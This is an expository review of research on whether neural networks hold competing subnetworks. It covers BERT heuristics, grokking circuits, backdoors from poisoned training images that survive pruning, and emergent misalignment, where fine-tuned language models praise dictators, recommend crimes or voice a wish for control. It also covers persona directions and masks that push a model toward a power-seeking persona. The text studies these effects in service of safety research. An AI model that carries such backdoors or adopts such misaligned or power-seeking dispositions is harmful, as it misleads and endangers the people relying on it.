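McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to the training data, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

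McCoy and colleagues then used a test set called HANS, which contains sentences on which shallow rules give the wrong answer. One such rule is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. It fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so a copy that scores 0% is consistently applying the wrong rule.

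The copies also shared many mistakes. All 100 mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 familiar examples, and none scored above 4% on passive sentences designed so that the word rule fails. Requiring several copies to agree would therefore catch many errors on swapped sentences but almost none on passive ones.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies. Grouping the copies by how well they handled the misleading sentences gave essentially the same groups as grouping them by mode connectivity. Copies that used grammar and copies that used the word rule ended up in separate low-loss regions, even though they started from the same pretrained weights.

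The models differ in the rules they use to label pairs of sentences. Labelling is all they do, so the experiment gives no evidence about goals. It also compares separate training runs, so it doesn't show whether a model that uses one rule contains a subnetwork that uses the other.

### Subnetworks that share a core

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for similar variation inside a single fine-tuned BERT. They froze its weights and trained a mask over its attention heads and feedforward layers, so that the remaining subnetwork imitated the full model on familiar sentences. They replaced each deleted part's output with its average over the training data rather than zero. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds, deleting half the parts each time.

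The subnetworks came within about three percentage points of the full model on familiar sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on new ones. It ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on "if" sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on "if" sentences, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2% on the same two types.

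The full model scored 86.7% on the swaps and 33.0% on the "if" sentences, so one subnetwork outperformed it on the latter. The search for masks used only familiar sentences, which left the subnetworks' behaviour on other types largely to chance. Some of the variation may therefore come from the pruning rather than from complete alternative solutions the model was already using.

One possible explanation is that the network begins with several separate solutions and training settles on one of them. Bhaskar and colleagues call this the competing subnetworks hypothesis and test two of its predictions. The first is that the different solutions use different parts of the network. The second is that the network's effective size, meaning the size of the smallest subnetwork that nearly matches its accuracy, falls when the network begins to generalise, because a small general solution replaces a larger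 one.

Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including much smaller ones that almost always applied the word rule. If 12 masks each kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number of heads in all 12 would be $144 \times 0.3^{12}$, or about 0.00008. The nine heads were also in the subnetworks taken from the model just before it began to generalise. When generalisation began, the model's effective size on the new sentence types rose sharply.

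Four of the nine heads mostly link words that occur in both sentences, which the word rule requires. Removing them made the full model much less accurate on misleading sentences, whereas it should have helped if the heads belonged to a rival solution. The table gives the full model's accuracy in percent after deleting individual heads.

| Heads deleted | Familiar sentences | Swapped subject and object | Misleading prepositions |
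|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| All three | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple features and then adds heads that use them to compute something better. A network with two units can illustrate this. Let $o$ be 1 if the second sentence uses only words from the first, and let $s$ be 1 if their order has changed. A second unit computes $r = \max(0, o + s - 1)$, and the network answers "yes" if $o - 2r$ is positive. When the words match, the score is 1 if they are in the original order and −1 if the order has changed, so the network answers correctly in both cases.

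Deleting $r$ leaves a subnetwork that follows the word rule and answers "yes" both times. But if we set $o$ to zero, $r$ also becomes zero, and the network can't distinguish the two cases. The shallow rule is a component of the better one, though it also works alone.

The result is strong evidence against separate solutions made of different heads. But a single head can contribute to more than one computation, so solutions could still compete on a finer scale. Bhaskar and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other language models from the same period. They warn that models with seven billion or more parameters might learn differently.

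### Where two subnetworks do seem to compete

The competing subnetworks hypothesis came from experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to generalise only much later. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking in a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three from the examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 rectified linear units on only 1,000 examples.

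Merrill and colleagues looked for the units that controlled the output by deleting those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as no prediction changed. The remaining subnetwork was large before the network generalised, but afterwards it had only six or eight units in each of five runs. A network can compute the product of three such numbers with eight units, one for each of their $2^3$ combinations, and the researchers also found a way to do it with six. They suspect the trained networks use something similar.

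The few units that came to dominate the network's output started with weights of ordinary size. Shortly before the network generalised, their weights grew rapidly while most of the others shrank. Merrill and colleagues attribute this change to weight decay, which becomes the main influence once the training loss is close to zero. The small subnetwork then reproduced the full network's answers on the test set, while the remaining units' answers matched the full network's less often.

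Merrill and colleagues compared each subnetwork with the intact network throughout training, which gives better evidence of competition than testing a subnetwork alone. Their comparison shows one way of computing the answer replacing another. But the units that took over didn't already solve the task when training began, and their growth depended on training the whole network. Both subnetworks also performed the same task, so the change was again in the rule used to perform it.

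The results may differ from those for BERT because the tasks differ. In the parity task, knowing two of the three numbers gives no information about the answer, so there is no partly successful rule to build on. In the BERT task, comparing words gives the right answer for many sentence pairs and provides information that a better rule can use.

### Removing a misleading cue

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network that relies on a misleading cue can contain a less biased subnetwork. Suppose an image classifier multiplies a colour score by three and adds a shape score, where each score is 1 or −1. When the scores differ, the colour score determines the class. A mask that deletes the colour score leaves a subnetwork that classifies by shape.

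In this example, the shape rule somewhat influences the intact network's output, but not enough to decide the answer when the cues conflict. Someone also has to know that colour is the misleading cue. If researchers choose a mask by testing it on examples where colour and shape disagree, those examples supply information that the original training data lacked. The existence proofs for lottery tickets showed that choosing a mask can achieve much the same result as training weights.

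A less biased subnetwork is useful, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that the original network had a competing sub-model. It would help to check whether the shape units already tracked shape before masking. In *SFP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose a pruning method that targets misleading features, a practical use for the idea whichever explanation is right.

### Backdoors that survive pruning

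Backdoors are a clearer case of a behaviour that one part of a network can carry. In the *Quarantine* experiments, Chen and colleagues added a small patch to 1% of the training images and trained classifiers to assign patched images to one chosen class. They then repeatedly pruned the smallest weights and retrained the rest on the same poisoned data.

Both normal accuracy and the backdoor survived until about 90% of the weights had been deleted. Beyond 99%, the backdoor could still work after normal accuracy had collapsed. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch still produced the chosen class in 94.49% of cases, while accuracy on normal images fell to 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

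These two figures don't prove that the subnetwork still recognised the patch, because a subnetwork that assigned every image to the chosen class would also score 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. The researchers got better evidence by trying to reconstruct the patch, searching for the smallest change that made the subnetwork choose that class. If it always chose that class, no change would have been necessary, but the search found patches of substantial size. For three types of trigger, the reconstructed patches worked in 91.2% to 99.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% to 71.4% for patches reconstructed from the full network.

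The backdoor also works in the intact network whenever the patch is present, so pruning didn't create it. It came from the poisoned examples and is a narrow disposition to give the same wrong label each time. The classifier doesn't steer anything towards an outcome.

### Emergent misalignment and persona directions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Such a broad change might suggest that a hidden sub-model has taken control.

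Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern across many units rather than a particular set of units. From 2.1 million features, they selected those that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the effect of adding or subtracting each one.

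The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In text like the model's pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Its activity also separated every aligned model from every misaligned one in the main comparison. Several other features, most of them related to sarcasm or satire, had weaker effects of the same kind.

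Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, because predicting text requires it. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. This resembles the selection view in that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. But the model learned it during pretraining, and the evidence indicates that it is represented by directions in activation space rather than by a separate subnetwork.

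The distinction affects what a mask can do. If $h$ is the list of activations in a layer and $v$ is a direction of length 1, adding or removing the direction means

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a layer has two units, with $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The amount of $v$ in $h$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Removing the direction changes both activations and gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, which contains none of it. A mask that deletes the first unit gives $(0, 1)$, which still contains 0.8 of the direction. Deleting both units removes it completely, but also destroys everything else that they represent.

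The new behaviour is a disposition, since it shows up in answers on many subjects. Some of the models trained on insecure code gave answers about wanting control, but such answers are much weaker evidence of a goal than pursuing control in varied situations would be. Different training data produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions without increasing factual errors. A single hidden aim would not obviously produce this pattern.

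### Blocking the direction during training

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs such a direction, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the unmodified model read identical answers after two different instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. From the average differences in its activations, he obtained four main directions for each of four subjects. The sets for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 1 for identical sets and 0.00078 for random ones.

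Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The directions therefore influence the intact model, rather than appearing only when part of it is removed.

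However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it is unclear whether the intervention blocked only the broad persona or interfered with learning the bad examples at all. The directions came from a model that had already gone through pretraining and instruction training. They existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show that they existed in the random starting weights.

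Blocking the same directions in the weight updates, instead of the activations, made no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7%. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed to remove the disposition. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the relevant pattern formed again inside the directions that Nadaf had cleared. These failures are evidence against the idea that the disposition is located in one easily removable set of weights, at least in this model.

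*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on apparently minor features of the training data, so it may be less robust than it seems. A small number of good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained much of this. When response lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code reduced their model's measured misalignment to 0.1%, a result worth checking for similar effects.

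### Shared heads and shared weights

Some parts of a network may contribute much more than others to a direction in its activations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they estimated a direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They put the output of one fine-tuned attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations towards that direction.

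Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five had been chosen at random from the 368 heads tested, the expected number in common would be about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model and had the fine-tuned models answer questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The random heads came from the same layers as the top five.

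| Training data | No heads replaced | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The rest of each model kept running, so these heads contributed to misalignment in the intact network. Replacing them still left 11% to 23% of answers misaligned, so they weren't the only source. Transferring the five heads to the original model moved its activations only 22%, 48% and 52% of the way towards the three directions. The main behavioural test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

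Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. Swapping all three at once restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred, depending on the pair of copies. As a group, the heads therefore do similar work in all three copies, perhaps partly because the copies started from the same model.

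*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a related result for individual weights. The researchers identified weights important for emergent misalignment in one subject and deleted them before fine-tuning a model on another. This substantially reduced the misalignment and largely preserved general abilities. Deleting random weights, or the weights most important for harmful responses in general, did not have the same effect.

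The apparent conflict with Nadaf's failed weight edits may come from the timing of the interventions. Deleting weights before training can remove something that the new behaviour needs, while editing them afterwards may leave other routes to the same activations. Both results are consistent with a sparse set of weights helping to produce a direction that the rest of the network uses. Part of a network can be necessary without being a separate sub-model, just as BERT's word-comparing heads were necessary for a rule that they couldn't carry out alone.

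### Masks for different personas

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, make a stronger claim, that pretrained language models already contain separate subnetworks for different personas. They collect a small set of texts that fit a persona and record how active each unit is when the model reads them. Each weight then gets the score

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\, \bar{h}_j$$

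where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $\bar{h}_j$ is the average size of unit $j$'s activation. For each receiving unit, the mask keeps the connections with the highest scores. A weight of 0.5 gets a score of 1.0 if its input averages 2 on texts about seeking power, but only 0.2 if its input averages 0.4 on other texts.

In one test, the models had to choose answers that fitted a power-seeking persona. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 45.5% with a prompt describing the persona, 60.5% with the best mask and 69.5% after fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues call this a binary task, so guessing would give 50% if the answers were balanced. The masked model chose power-seeking answers somewhat more often, which is a change of disposition, but the test didn't measure whether it would seek power.

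Masks for opposite personality types were also nearly identical, differing on average in 0.75% to 1.34% of entries for four pairs of Myers–Briggs types. Two random masks that each kept 40% of the weights would differ in 48%. The personas therefore appear to use almost the same weights, with small differences that shift the model towards one personality or the other.

The masks change no weight values, but the texts used to choose them supply information about the desired persona. The model also showed that persona only after the mask had removed many of its connections. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pruning can change a model's persona without further training, but much weaker evidence that several complete personas compete inside the original model.

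### The conjecture about subliminal learning

The proposed link between lottery tickets and subliminal learning is still a conjecture. It attributes the transfer of a disposition from teacher to student to a sparse ticket that both models use because they share their starting weights. There is a simpler explanation for at least the first step of the student's training. Suppose the teacher's training changed the shared starting weights by a small amount $d$. For some input, let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to those weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot d$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

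$$\Delta w = \eta\,(g \cdot d)\, g, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta w \cdot d = \eta\,(g \cdot d)^2 \geq 0$$

The researchers who discovered subliminal learning proved that a single small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Their proof uses all the weights and doesn't involve a lottery ticket. If the models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and the guarantee no longer holds.

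One step doesn't explain the whole effect, so tickets could still matter over longer training. An experiment could test this by randomising the weights in the supposed ticket before training the student, and comparing the result with randomising the same number of other weights. If the ticket carries the disposition, only randomising the ticket should stop the transfer. Copying just the ticket's weights into an otherwise fresh network should make transfer possible again.

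Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, found that the training data affect how much misalignment a student inherits, while the teacher determines the subjects and tasks where it is strongest. This fits the view that the disposition comes from the teacher's training, but it doesn't test whether a sparse subnetwork transmits it.
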